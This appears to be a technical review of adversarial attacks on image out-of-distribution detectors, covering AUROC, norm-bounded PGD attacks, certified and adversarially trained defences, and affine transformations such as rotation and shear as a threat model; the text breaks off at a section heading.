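# Rotation, translation, shear and scaling as attacks on out-of-distribution detectors

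## What an out-of-distribution detector does and what it means to attack one

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a function that flags inputs unlike those in a machine-learning model's training data. For example, a classifier that reads traffic signs will label a photo of a cat as some sign, because signs are its only possible outputs. A detector can filter out the photo before it reaches the classifier. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* to show that detectors keep irrelevant inputs away from a system that might otherwise act on a meaningless answer.

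Detectors can fail by accident or because someone deliberately makes them fail. Most research on deliberate attacks allows only changes to each pixel that a person would hardly notice. But affine transformations, such as rotating, shifting, shearing or enlarging a photo of a cat, can alter the pixels far more and still leave a photo of the same cat. There is little direct evidence on how well detectors work under the most damaging of these transformations, and most of it comes from Yoon and colleagues, who used images only 32 pixels across.

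### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

An inlier is an input that belongs to the distribution behind the training data, and an outlier is one that does not. Yoon and colleagues define this precisely using a probability density p_in for the inliers. An input x is an outlier if p_in(x) = 0, meaning that the process that produced the training images could never produce x. Another definition treats any input whose density is below some small cut-off as an outlier. Yoon and colleagues prefer their own because density depends on the coordinates used to describe an image. A change of coordinates can stretch or squeeze a region and so change its density, but it does not change which images have zero density.

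Nobody knows p_in for real photographs, so experimenters use class labels to decide which images count as outliers. *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) takes its outliers from a different distribution that shares no class with the inliers. For example, a photograph of a cat is an outlier for a traffic sign classifier.

The detector assigns each input x a detector score f(x). A larger score means x is more likely to be an outlier, and the detector flags x when f(x) exceeds a threshold that the operator picks. Yoon and colleagues use this convention, as do Gursoy and Mansard (2026) in *TriScore*. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) use the opposite convention in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, where a high score marks an inlier.

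Suppose a detector gives three traffic signs scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and three cat photos scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.6, it accepts all the signs but also the cat at 0.4. With a threshold of 0.3, it rejects every cat but also the sign at 0.5. Researchers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random outlier gets a higher score than a random inlier. Three cats and three signs make nine pairs. The cat at 0.4 outscores two signs and the other two cats outscore all three, so the cat has the higher score in eight pairs and the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

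If an attacker alters the cat at 0.9 until its score drops to 0.15, the cat outscores only one sign, six of the nine pairs remain in order, and the AUROC falls to 0.67. If the attacker gets all three cats below 0.1, the AUROC is 0, because the detector ranks every cat as more sign-like than every sign. An attack can therefore make a detector do much worse than guessing, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

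The AUROC does not depend on whether high scores mark inliers or outliers. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, point out that negating every score and swapping which class counts as positive gives the same value. A detector with a high AUROC can still accept many outliers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, tested a simple detector on a classifier of everyday objects and found an average AUROC of 0.916 over six sets of outliers. When they set the threshold so that 95% of inliers passed, about 52% of the outliers also passed.

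### Where the score comes from

The oldest kind of score in this literature uses the classifier's own confidence. A classifier computes one raw number, a logit z_k, for each class k, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using low confidence to detect outliers, which gives f(x) = 1 − max_k p_k in the convention above. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

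A classifier's confidence is misleading if taken at face value. The exponential in the softmax exaggerates differences between logits, so logits of 5, 1 and 0 already give a confidence of 0.98. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. Confidence still separated the noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits mostly got even higher confidence. Detection therefore depends on how confidence ranks inputs rather than on its absolute value, and an attacker only has to disrupt that ranking.

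Other detectors measure distance between features, which are the activations of one of a network's inner layers. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, the gap between an input's features and the nearest class average, scaled by how much the training features vary in each direction. Others use generative models. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines the likelihood score as −log p(x), where p is a model of the inlier density, and the reconstruction score as the error that remains when a model trained on inliers tries to reproduce x. SSD and CSI, two of the detectors that Yoon and colleagues tested, compute their scores from self-supervised features, which a network learns without class labels from a task built out of the images themselves.

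Each family of detectors measures something slightly different from whether an input belongs. A likelihood model can give higher likelihoods to inputs that don't belong than to those that do, an error commonly called the "likelihood paradox" (*Geometry over Density*, 2026). Yoon and colleagues trained one such model, Glow, on photographs of animals and vehicles and tested it on pictures of house numbers. Its AUROC was 0.069, meaning that when a house number was paired with an animal or vehicle photograph, the house number got the higher likelihood about 93% of the time. Very plain or blurry images tend to produce this error.

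Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, raise a similar objection to detectors built on classifiers. Confidence reflects how sure the classifier is about which known label to assign, and feature distance reflects whether the features look unusual, but a classifier learns only the features it needs to separate its own classes. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and the Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of only 0.537, barely above chance, without any attack. The argument seems right for these detectors, and it matters for attacks because an attacker has little left to do where a classifier's features already fail to separate an outlier from the inliers.

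Because single scores are weak, Gursoy and Mansard add three together. The first is a variant of the energy score, which combines all the logits. The second estimates how close the input is to a class boundary, and the third checks whether the prediction stays the same under mirroring and a mild crop.

### Two directions of attack

An attack on a detector alters an input so that its score falls on the wrong side of the threshold. Chen and colleagues name each attack after the kind of input the attacker starts with. An outlier attack alters an outlier until the detector classifies it as an inlier, and an inlier attack alters an inlier until the detector classifies it as an outlier.

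The two kinds of attack cause different harms. Chen and colleagues picture a mailbox that gets past the detector in a self-driving car. The classifier must label it as some sign, perhaps a stop sign, which would make the car brake unnecessarily. The cat photo could do the same. In an inlier attack, the detector throws out a genuine stop sign and the car does not stop. How bad this is depends on what the system does with the inputs it flags. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Data* that a car should alert its driver and hand over control when it meets something unfamiliar. In such a car, an inlier attack would produce false alarms, which are less dangerous than a missed stop sign, at least until the driver learns to ignore them.

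Both attacks are optimisation problems over T(x), the set of altered versions of x that the attacker may submit. An outlier attack looks for the member of T(x) with the smallest f, and an inlier attack looks for the member with the largest. The choice of T(x) is part of what security researchers call a threat model, which also specifies what the attacker knows and what counts as success. If T(x) is large, an attack can't try every member. It therefore gives only a lower bound on the detector's true error, as Chen and colleagues note, and it may fail only because it searched poorly.

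Most research has focused on outlier attacks. Chen and colleagues describe their work as the first to consider inlier attacks on detectors, and some recent defences, such as the one in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025), are designed to withstand both. Yoon and colleagues study only outlier attacks.

### Attacking the detector and attacking the label

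Altering a stop sign so that the classifier labels it "speed limit" is an attack on the classifier's label, not the detector's score. Karunanayake and colleagues distinguish the two in their survey, using "robust OOD detection" for withstanding attacks on the detector and "unified robustness" for methods that handle both attacks on the label and ordinary, unaltered outliers.

A single attack can fool both the classifier and the detector when the detector's score is based on confidence. Sehwag and colleagues observe that if an attacker alters an outlier until the classifier assigns it a chosen class with high confidence, the image also evades any detector that flags low confidence. *DARTS* (2018), an earlier study of traffic-sign classifiers, describes altered logos and blank signs that a classifier labels with high confidence as the traffic sign of the attacker's choice.

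In an inlier attack, fooling the detector is a different goal from changing the predicted label. Against a confidence score, the attacker wants the class probabilities to be as even as possible. With 43 kinds of sign, the confidence can fall towards 1/43, about 0.02, while "stop" may remain the top answer. Against a feature-distance score, the attacker has to move the network's internal activations, which changing the label does not guarantee.

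Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag an inlier that someone has altered to make a classifier mislabel it. Chen and colleagues argue that a slightly altered stop sign is still a stop sign, so the detector should let it pass. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs described below, detectors flagged only 4% to 13% of such images, at a threshold that flags 5% of unaltered inliers. Gursoy and Mansard think detectors should catch these images, and report that several strong detectors do little better than random guessing on them for at least one of the four networks they tried. The two sets of measurements broadly agree, but the researchers differ on whether a low flagging rate counts as success. Gursoy and Mansard also state that their attacks do not adapt to the detector, so a good result in their test is weak evidence that a detector would withstand an attacker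 who targets f(x) itself.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the network's parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. These definitions come from NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which also describes a range of "gray-box" attacks between the two. White-box access is unrealistic for most attackers, but studying it shows what the worst adversary could do. It lets the attacker compute the gradient of the score with respect to every pixel and change the pixels in the direction that helps the attack, as Chen and colleagues do.

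Black-box attackers search for a successful input by querying the system. Some systems return a numerical score with each query, while others return only the final decision, which makes the search harder. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Sehwag and colleagues carried out a black-box attack on Clarifai, a commercial content-moderation service, by estimating gradients from the probabilities it returned. Yoon and colleagues also assume black-box access, and their search uses only the value of f(x). A detector that fails in their experiments therefore fails against an attacker with fairly modest means, though one who can see the exact score and query the detector thousands of times.

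Actual attackers may use simple image changes rather than numerical optimisation. NIST describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector of phishing web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, they identified 100 adversarial ones. Attackers had made these with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of numerical optimisation. Cropping a picture and resizing what remains amounts to enlarging and shifting it. The target was a phishing classifier, so the case is not direct evidence about OOD detectors, but it is some reason to take crude geometric changes seriously.

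### The image sets

Three public image datasets recur in this research. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits from house numbers, and CelebA contains celebrity faces. Yoon and colleagues use CIFAR-10 images as inliers and images from the other two as outliers. Every image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. They crop the CelebA faces to 140 by 140 pixels before shrinking them to this size. Each AUROC they report compares 10,000 inliers with 5,000 outliers, which gives 50 million pairs rather than the nine in the worked example.

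Whether an image is an outlier depends on the model. Chen and colleagues train one of their classifiers on 43 kinds of German traffic sign, so a picture of a cat is an outlier for it, and they use CIFAR-10, which includes cats, as one of the outlier sets. Without an attacker, the outliers are not hard to detect. The plain confidence detector has an AUROC of 0.98, averaged over six outlier sets.

The pairing of CIFAR-10 with SVHN became popular after likelihood models failed badly on it. At least seven of the later detectors that Yoon and colleagues tested score nearly perfectly on it, so it is no longer useful for comparing them. CelebA is harder for some of them even before any attack. The Mahalanobis detector drops from 0.993 on SVHN to 0.796 on CelebA. Tuning may explain part of this, because its layer weights were chosen using 1,000 SVHN images. But CSI, which was not tuned this way,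 also drops, from 0.998 to 0.890.

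## Norm-bounded attacks on confidence, and what they leave out

Nearly all published attacks on OOD detectors limit how much the attacker may change an image's pixel values. This limit makes an attack easy to define, and for some networks it lets researchers prove that no attack within the limit can succeed. It also rules out most affine transformations.

### Norm balls and the search inside them

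An image is a list of numbers, here between 0 and 1, and so is the difference between two images. A norm measures the size of that difference. The l-infinity norm is the largest single change to any pixel value, and the l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. A norm ball contains every image x′ within a fixed radius ε of a given image x:

l-infinity ball: |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

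l2 ball: √(Σ_i (x′_i − x_i)²) ≤ ε

An attack with an l-infinity radius of 0.01 can change a pixel value of 0.50 to anything between 0.49 and 0.51, and it can change all 3,072 values of a small colour image at once. Image files usually store 256 levels of brightness, so 0.01 is about two and a half levels. Most recent work uses a radius of 8/255, which is eight levels, or about 0.031.

Against a detector that relies on confidence, the attacker looks for the image in the ball with the highest confidence. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step many times:

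x ← Π[x + α · sign(∇ log Conf(x))]

The sign of the gradient shows whether increasing or decreasing each pixel value raises confidence. The step size is α, and Π moves any value outside the ball, or outside the range from 0 to 1, to the nearest allowed value.

The damage can be severe even at a radius of 0.01. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) attacked several confidence detectors that treated CIFAR-10 photographs as inliers. One used outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to spread its probabilities evenly on a large collection of unrelated images. With SVHN house numbers as the outliers, its AUROC fell from 0.976 to 0.037 under attack. A classifier with ordinary training had a lower AUROC before the attack, 0.877, but a higher one after it, 0.106.

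Such figures depend on a thorough search. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran 500 steps from each of five starting points, but this was not enough for some networks. Their networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, t) for an input t. If every unit in a layer receives a negative input, the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. They partly got round this by attacking one network and trying the resulting images on another. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein later broke two published defences with better adapted attacks in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (2021).

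### Training against the attack

An obvious defence is to run the attack during training and penalise the network for whatever the attack finds. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, did this with ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training). Its loss has two parts:

(average classification loss on inliers) + λ · (average over outliers z of the largest log Conf(u) with |u_i − z_i| ≤ ε for every i)

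PGD finds a point where confidence is approximately highest, and training then adjusts the network's weights to lower the confidence there. The constant λ sets the weight of this objective relative to classifying inliers correctly. Hein and colleagues used blurred noise and images with shuffled pixels as outliers, which are so far from real photographs that the attack could use a radius of 0.3. Bitterwolf and colleagues adapted ACET to CIFAR-10, using a huge set of web photographs as training outliers and a radius of 0.01. This version's AUROC against SVHN was 0.966 without an attack and 0.880 under one, compared with 0.037 for outlier exposure.

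ACET does not perturb inliers during training, so it offers little protection against inlier attacks. Chen and colleagues address this with ALOE, which perturbs both inliers and outliers. For each inlier, it searches the ball for the version to which the network gives the lowest probability of the correct class. For each outlier, it searches for the version on which the class probabilities are furthest from even. The network then trains on these perturbed versions. They report that this raised AUROC under attack on CIFAR-10 by up to 58.4 percentage points over the previous best method, though at a radius of only 1/255.

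*ATOM* (2020) selects training outliers close to the current boundary between inliers and outliers, because most random outliers are easy to recognise and leave that boundary loose. It trains on the selected outliers, attacking some of them, so that the network learns to keep a margin at the boundary. It gives outliers a class of their own, and the probability of that class is the detector score.

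### A certificate from interval bounds

Attacks give only a lower bound on the worst-case confidence, while a certificate gives an upper bound because it is a proof that no image in the ball exceeds a stated confidence.

Bitterwolf and colleagues obtain certificates with a method they call GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection). It uses interval bound propagation, which carries a range of possible values through the network instead of a single value. For the input, the range runs from lo = x − ε to hi = x + ε. A layer with weights W, offsets b and ReLU function σ turns the old range into a new one:

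hi_new = σ(W⁺ · hi + W⁻ · lo + b)

lo_new = σ(W⁺ · lo + W⁻ · hi + b)

Here W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. A unit with weights 2 and −1, no offset, and inputs 0.50 and 0.30 has an output of 0.70. With a radius of 0.01, the largest possible output is 2 × 0.51 − 0.29 = 0.73, which uses the highest first input and the lowest second input. The smallest is 2 × 0.49 − 0.31 = 0.67.

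These ranges are safe but loose, because the calculation allows every unit to reach its extreme independently, and a single image can rarely push them all that far at once. The excess grows from layer to layer, and Meinke and colleagues explain that this is why GOOD only works with fairly shallow networks.

Confidence depends on the differences between logits, so the next step bounds the difference between each pair of classes k and j in the last layer:

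D_kj = (W_k − W_j)⁺ · hi + (W_k − W_j)⁻ · lo + b_k − b_j

Bounding the two logits separately and then subtracting would give a wider range, because it would allow the same unit to be high for one class and low for the other.

The last step turns these differences into a bound on confidence. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(f_k), where f_k is the logit of class k, gives p_k = 1 / Σ_j exp(−(f_k − f_j)). This increases with every difference f_k − f_j, so putting in the upper bounds gives, for every image x′ in the ball,

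Conf(x′) ≤ max_k 1 / Σ_j exp(−D_kj)

If there are ten classes and D_kj is 0.97 for every pair of different classes, the bound is 1 / (1 + 9 × exp(−0.97)), or about 22.7%. Bitterwolf and colleagues certify this bound for a CIFAR-10 classifier shown a photograph of a chimpanzee, where complete uncertainty would be 10%. A classifier trained with outlier exposure had low confidence on the same photograph, but an attack within the same radius made its confidence high.

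GOOD trains the network to make the largest D_kj small on outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues then compute a guaranteed AUROC by giving each outlier its certified maximum confidence and comparing it with unaltered inliers. With CIFAR-10 as inliers and a radius of 0.01, the strictest version of GOOD guarantees an AUROC of 0.542 against CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 other classes), 0.569 against SVHN and 0.610 against photographs of classrooms. These guarantees are only slightly better than chance. This version also does worse than ordinary training when there is no attack, with an AUROC against CIFAR-100 of 0.700 compared with 0.843.

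Part of the trouble is that the web photographs used as training outliers include some that belong to CIFAR-10's own classes, and forcing low confidence on those also lowers confidence on real inliers. A milder version certifies only the easiest 80% of training outliers. It reaches 0.856 against CIFAR-100 without an attack and guarantees 0.423. The guarantee is below chance but well above the 0.110 to which an actual attack reduces outlier exposure. GOOD does far better when the inliers are house numbers, which look nothing like the outliers. It then guarantees 0.981 against CIFAR-10 images at three times the radius.

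Bitterwolf and colleagues also applied AutoAugment, an aggressive set of random image changes that includes rotations, shifts and shears, to both inliers and outliers during training. GOOD's training therefore covered small balls around many transformed outliers, but the certificate for a test image covers only the ball around that image. If someone rotates the chimpanzee photograph by 20 degrees, the 22.7% no longer applies, and the rotated version needs its own certificate.

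Meinke and colleagues remove GOOD's limits on network design with ProoD. They train a small separate network to estimate the probability q(x) that an input is an inlier, and they certify only that network, so the classifier can be any network. The final class probabilities mix the classifier's output, with weight q(x), and a uniform distribution over the K classes, with weight 1 − q(x). Even if an attacker drives the classifier's confidence to 1, the final confidence cannot exceed q + (1 − q)/K. With ten classes and a certified maximum of 0.1 for q, this bound is 0.19. ProoD loses almost no accuracy or ordinary detection performance, but its certificates cover the same l-infinity balls as GOOD's.

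### Recent defences and their tests

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, argued that earlier tests had been too weak. They raised the radius to 8/255, attacked both inliers and outliers, and found almost all earlier defences worse than random guessing. Their own method, ATD, trains a network to tell inliers from outliers using features from a classifier that was adversarially trained beforehand. A second network generates fake outlier features so that the first trains on a wider range of outliers.

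Later work has mostly kept this form of test. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, add a penalty whenever a small perturbation changes the network's class probabilities, on inliers and on outliers. A further term is there to protect accuracy on unaltered images. Their comparison used one training set-up for all methods, with CIFAR-10 as inliers, CIFAR-100 as outliers and an l-infinity radius of 8/255. It gave these AUROCs:

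| Method | No attack | Outliers attacked | Inliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.906 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| ATOM | 0.914 | 0.498 | 0.033 | 0.001 |
| ALOE | 0.738 | 0.537 | 0.508 | 0.319 |
| ATD | 0.801 | 0.605 | 0.536 | 0.350 |
| HALO | 0.834 | 0.675 | 0.669 | 0.489 |

Even HALO does slightly worse than chance when the attacker can alter both inliers and outliers. ATOM is moderately robust to the outlier attacks it was trained on, but it fails against inlier attacks of the same size.

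Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *RODEO*, generate better outliers for adversarial training. They find words close in meaning to an inlier label, such as "nail" for "screw", and use an image generator to turn inlier photographs into pictures of those things. With CIFAR-10 as inliers, they report an average AUROC of 0.932 without an attack and 0.695 under 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255. The average includes easy outliers such as handwritten digits. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, tested RODEO with only CIFAR-100 as outliers and got 0.756 without an attack and 0.378 under attack. Their own detector, AROS, scored 0.882 and 0.801 in the same test. It uses a network designed so that small disturbances to its features die out.

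*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) presents ROSS, which needs no retraining. ROSS scores 25 copies of an input, each with random noise added, and takes the median. Inputs that already look like inliers get a bonus if their scores vary little across copies. With CIFAR-10 as inliers and outlier attacks at 8/255, the best version had an average AUROC of 0.588, while plain confidence fell to 0.038. The attack followed gradients of the underlying score rather than ROSS's smoothed score, which probably makes ROSS look more robust than it is. Stoica and colleagues leave to future work shifts from generative models and semantic perturbations, which change an image but keep what it shows.

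### What a one-pixel shift does

If an image 32 pixels wide and high has a black left half and a white right half, shifting it one pixel to the right turns one column of 32 pixels from white to black. Each pixel has three colour values, so 96 values change by 1 and the rest stay the same. The l2 distance between the two images is √96, or about 9.8. The farthest point of an l-infinity ball of radius 0.01 is only 0.01 × √3072, or about 0.55, from the centre, and for a radius of 8/255 the distance is about 1.7. The shifted image is far outside both balls, although few people would notice the difference.

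A hard edge at full contrast is an extreme case, but a one-pixel shift can also move a smooth image outside the 8/255 ball. Suppose an image 32 pixels wide brightens evenly from black on the left to white on the right. Neighbouring columns differ by 1/31, or about 0.032, so a one-pixel shift changes nearly every value by slightly more than 8/255, which is about 0.031. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, make the general point that for most images a one-pixel shift is subtle to a person but large in any such norm.

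Larger balls would not solve this, because they would include images with different content long before they included all the images with the same content. To contain the shifted edge, an l-infinity ball needs a radius of 1, which is large enough to contain every possible image, including all the inliers. An l2 ball needs a radius of 9.8, which would let an attacker repaint any 32 pixels in any colours.

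### Enlarging an image and multiplying its pixels

Geometric scaling is an affine transformation of the image that changes the size of objects by moving pixel values to new positions. "Scaling" can also mean multiplying every pixel value by a number α, which is not an affine transformation of the image in this sense because it changes the brightness without moving anything.

Hein and colleagues proved that multiplying almost any input x by a growing factor α drives a ReLU network's confidence towards 1, under the mild condition that no two classes have identical weights in any of the network's linear regions. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many such regions, and within each one its logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. As α grows, αx moves outwards along a straight line and eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the differences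 between the logits grow linearly with α. For example, if there are two classes and one leads the other by 0.1 × α, the confidence is 0.73 at α = 10 and 0.993 at α = 50. The same happens in detectors that rescale the logits before computing confidence.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because it requires inputs without an upper limit and pixel values stop at 1. It therefore doesn't directly explain why detectors fail on images far from the training data. An image whose brightest value is 0.8 can be multiplied by at most 1.25 before it leaves the allowed range. Geometric enlargement keeps every value in that range however large the cat becomes, so the theorem gives no reason to expect high confidence on an enlarged cat. Experiments are needed to find out whether a detector fails on one.

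### The argument against relying on norm balls

The case against treating these tests as sufficient has three premises:

1. An attacker may submit any outlier.
2. Some outliers within the attacker's reach deceive the detector and lie outside the small balls that the test covered.
3. Robustness inside those balls does not imply robustness outside them.

If all of them are true, a detector can do well in every test described above and still be easy to fool.

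How freely an attacker can choose an input depends on the system. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep the content, but viewers will tolerate odd cropping or a large border. Someone who wants to get any objectionable picture onto a social network can pick any that works, and spammers design their images from scratch. The norm-ball setting would best fit an attacker who has to start from a given image and make only undetectable changes. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would need to do this and, in 2018, found no compelling example. The premise that an attacker can choose any input is too strong as a general rule, since the streamer cannot replace the boxing match. But the argument still works if the attacker can submit any version of an outlier that keeps its content. Chen and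 colleagues begin with this weaker premise. They define the attacker's options as all changes that preserve an image's meaning, and then test a small l-infinity ball because the field commonly uses one.

Deceptive outliers certainly exist outside the tested balls, and an attacker who is free to choose any image can find them without altering one. The strictest version of GOOD has an AUROC of 0.755 against unaltered SVHN images, so it ranks about a quarter of inlier-outlier pairs in the wrong order. The attacker can submit a house number that the detector accepts. An attacker who has to keep the content of a particular image needs transformations. Yoon and colleagues searched directly for deceptive transformations, and a later section covers their results.

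Every outlier, including every shifted or rotated one, is the centre of its own ball. If a detector were robust in small balls around all possible outliers, no deceptive outliers would be left. Actual tests, however, attack only a sample of perhaps a thousand images from each set and report an average, so they leave most of these balls untested. Researchers could narrow this gap in coverage by attacking or certifying balls around transformed images as well.

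A bound on the detector score inside a norm ball places no limit on the score outside it, so robustness inside the ball does not guarantee robustness beyond it. Networks might still generalise in practice, and there is some evidence that they do. GOOD's guarantees carry over to kinds of outlier that were absent from its training, and to somewhat larger radii. But ATOM's collapse under inlier attacks shows that robustness can extend little beyond the attacks used in training.

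Mirzaei and Mathis provide the most direct comparison, testing detectors under both PGD and ordinary image damage such as noise, blur and fog. With CIFAR-10 as inliers and CIFAR-100 as outliers, RODEO had an AUROC of 0.378 under PGD, while CATEX, a detector without adversarial training, had 0.008. RODEO lost this large advantage on damaged images, where it averaged 0.710 and CATEX averaged 0.749. Relative to its own score on clean images, RODEO still lost less than CATEX, and AROS was best in both tests, so some robustness may carry over. The test on damaged images did not search for the worst case and included no affine transformations. The next section describes work on ordinary classifiers showing that networks trained against l-infinity attacks can still fail under rotation.

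The premises hold well enough to show that robustness in norm balls is not sufficient, but they do not show that any particular detector fails under affine transformations.

### What can be said for norm balls

Norm balls are precise enough that any two laboratories can check whether an image lies within 8/255 of another, whereas nobody has a formula for whether an image still shows a cat. Their simple shape also makes it easy to start computing interval bounds. These are good reasons to use norm balls, but a rotation angle and a scale factor are just as exact, even if proofs about them are harder. A precise rule also does not guarantee a reliable measurement. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences of classifiers that later work found to be weaker than first reported, and most of that research used norm balls.

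A stronger defence is that robustness inside the ball is necessary, even if it is not sufficient. An outlier with invisible changes is still an outlier, and a detector whose AUROC drops to 0.037 at a radius of 0.01 has failed, whatever else it can do. This is right for attackers who control the exact pixel values, but not for someone who can only tilt a printed picture in front of a camera and so cannot make the fine changes that PGD finds. A detector could be weak inside the ball and still be good enough against that attacker.

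It is also fair to ask for evidence that attackers behave as the critics suppose. Yoon and colleagues object that pixel perturbations are unlikely to occur naturally or have nothing to do with an image's content, and present their own variations as more realistic. Gilmer and colleagues insist that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons should supply at least one convincing example of it. That standard applies to affine attacks as much as to norm balls. Gilmer and colleagues describe video pirates who crop films or re-film a television screen to get past copyright filters, and the phishing pages mentioned earlier used cropping and blurring. There is no evidence in either case that the attackers searched systematically for the crop or rotation that the detector handles worst. The examples therefore support studying geometric changes more than they support assuming that an attacker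 will find the most damaging one.

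## Affine transformations as a threat model, and the search for the worst case

An affine threat model lets the attacker only rotate, shift, shear and resize an image, within stated limits. The set of images the attacker can produce has at most six dimensions, compared with 3,072 for a norm ball around a small colour image, but it extends much farther from the original. With so few dimensions, a thorough search is often feasible, although the gradient methods that work well inside norm balls work badly here.

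### The matrix and the order of operations

Measure positions from the centre of the image, with x pointing right and y pointing up. An affine transformation moves the point (x, y) to

x′ = a·x + b·y + t_x

y′ = c·x + d·y + t_y

The numbers a, b, c and d form a matrix A with rows (a, b) and (c, d), and t_x and t_y are shifts. Each basic transformation is a special case:

| Transformation | Rows of A | Shift |
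|---|---|---|
| Rotation by angle θ | (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ) | none |
| Scaling by s_x and s_y | (s_x, 0) and (0, s_y) | none |
| Shear by h | (1, h) and (0, 1) | none |
| Translation | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (t_x, t_y) |

Shear shifts each row of the image sideways in proportion to its vertical position, so a square becomes a parallelogram. A negative scale factor in the same matrix would also mirror the image, but the threat models in this section allow only positive factors.

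The order in which transformations are applied can change the result. Rotating the point (10, 0) by 30 degrees moves it to (10 cos 30°, 10 sin 30°) = (8.66, 5), and then shifting it 3 pixels to the right moves it to (11.66, 5). If the shift comes first, the point moves to (13, 0) and then to (11.26, 6.50), about a pixel and a half from the other result, because the rotation also turns the shift. Similarly, doubling the width after the rotation moves the point to (17.32, 5), while doubling it before moves the point to (17.32, 10). Rotation and scaling give the same result in either order only if the scaling is the same in both directions.

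The attacker in Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotates an image about its centre and then shifts it, which takes three parameters. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, add one scale factor, for four in total. The full affine family has six parameters: a rotation angle, a shear, two scale factors and two shifts.

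Affine transformations keep parallel lines parallel, but a photo of a flat road sign taken from one side does not, because the sign's far edge looks shorter than its near edge. Modeling that view requires a homography, which divides both new coordinates by a number that depends on the position. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that an affine transformation is the special case in which this number is always 1. The affine threat model therefore covers turning a printed picture while holding it square to the camera, but not tilting it away from the camera.

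### From positions to pixel values

The point (8.66, 5) lies between pixels, so no single pixel can take the old value from (10, 0). Software avoids this by working backwards from each pixel of the new image. It applies the inverse transformation to find the matching position in the original, then estimates the value there. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) defines rotation, translation, shear and scaling of images in this way.

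Take an image 33 pixels wide and high, which has a pixel exactly at its centre. After a rotation by 30 degrees, the new pixel at (10, 0) comes from (8.66, −5) in the original. The nearest pixels are at (8, −5) and (9, −5), and bilinear interpolation weights them by closeness, at 0.34 and 0.66. If their values are 0.2 and 0.8, the new value is 0.34 × 0.2 + 0.66 × 0.8, or about 0.60. When neither coordinate is a whole number, four pixels contribute, and the pixel at (k, l) gets the weight

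max(0, 1 − |x − k|) · max(0, 1 − |y − l|)

Interpolation also blurs the image, because it averages neighbouring pixels. If an image consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, a sideways shift of half a pixel turns every value into 0.5 and the stripes disappear. This complicates tests of detectors, because likelihood models tend to score blurry outliers like inliers even without an attack. A rotated outlier might get past such a detector because of the blur rather than the angle. Rotations by 90 degrees and shifts by whole pixels need no interpolation, so they can help separate the two effects.

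### The empty border

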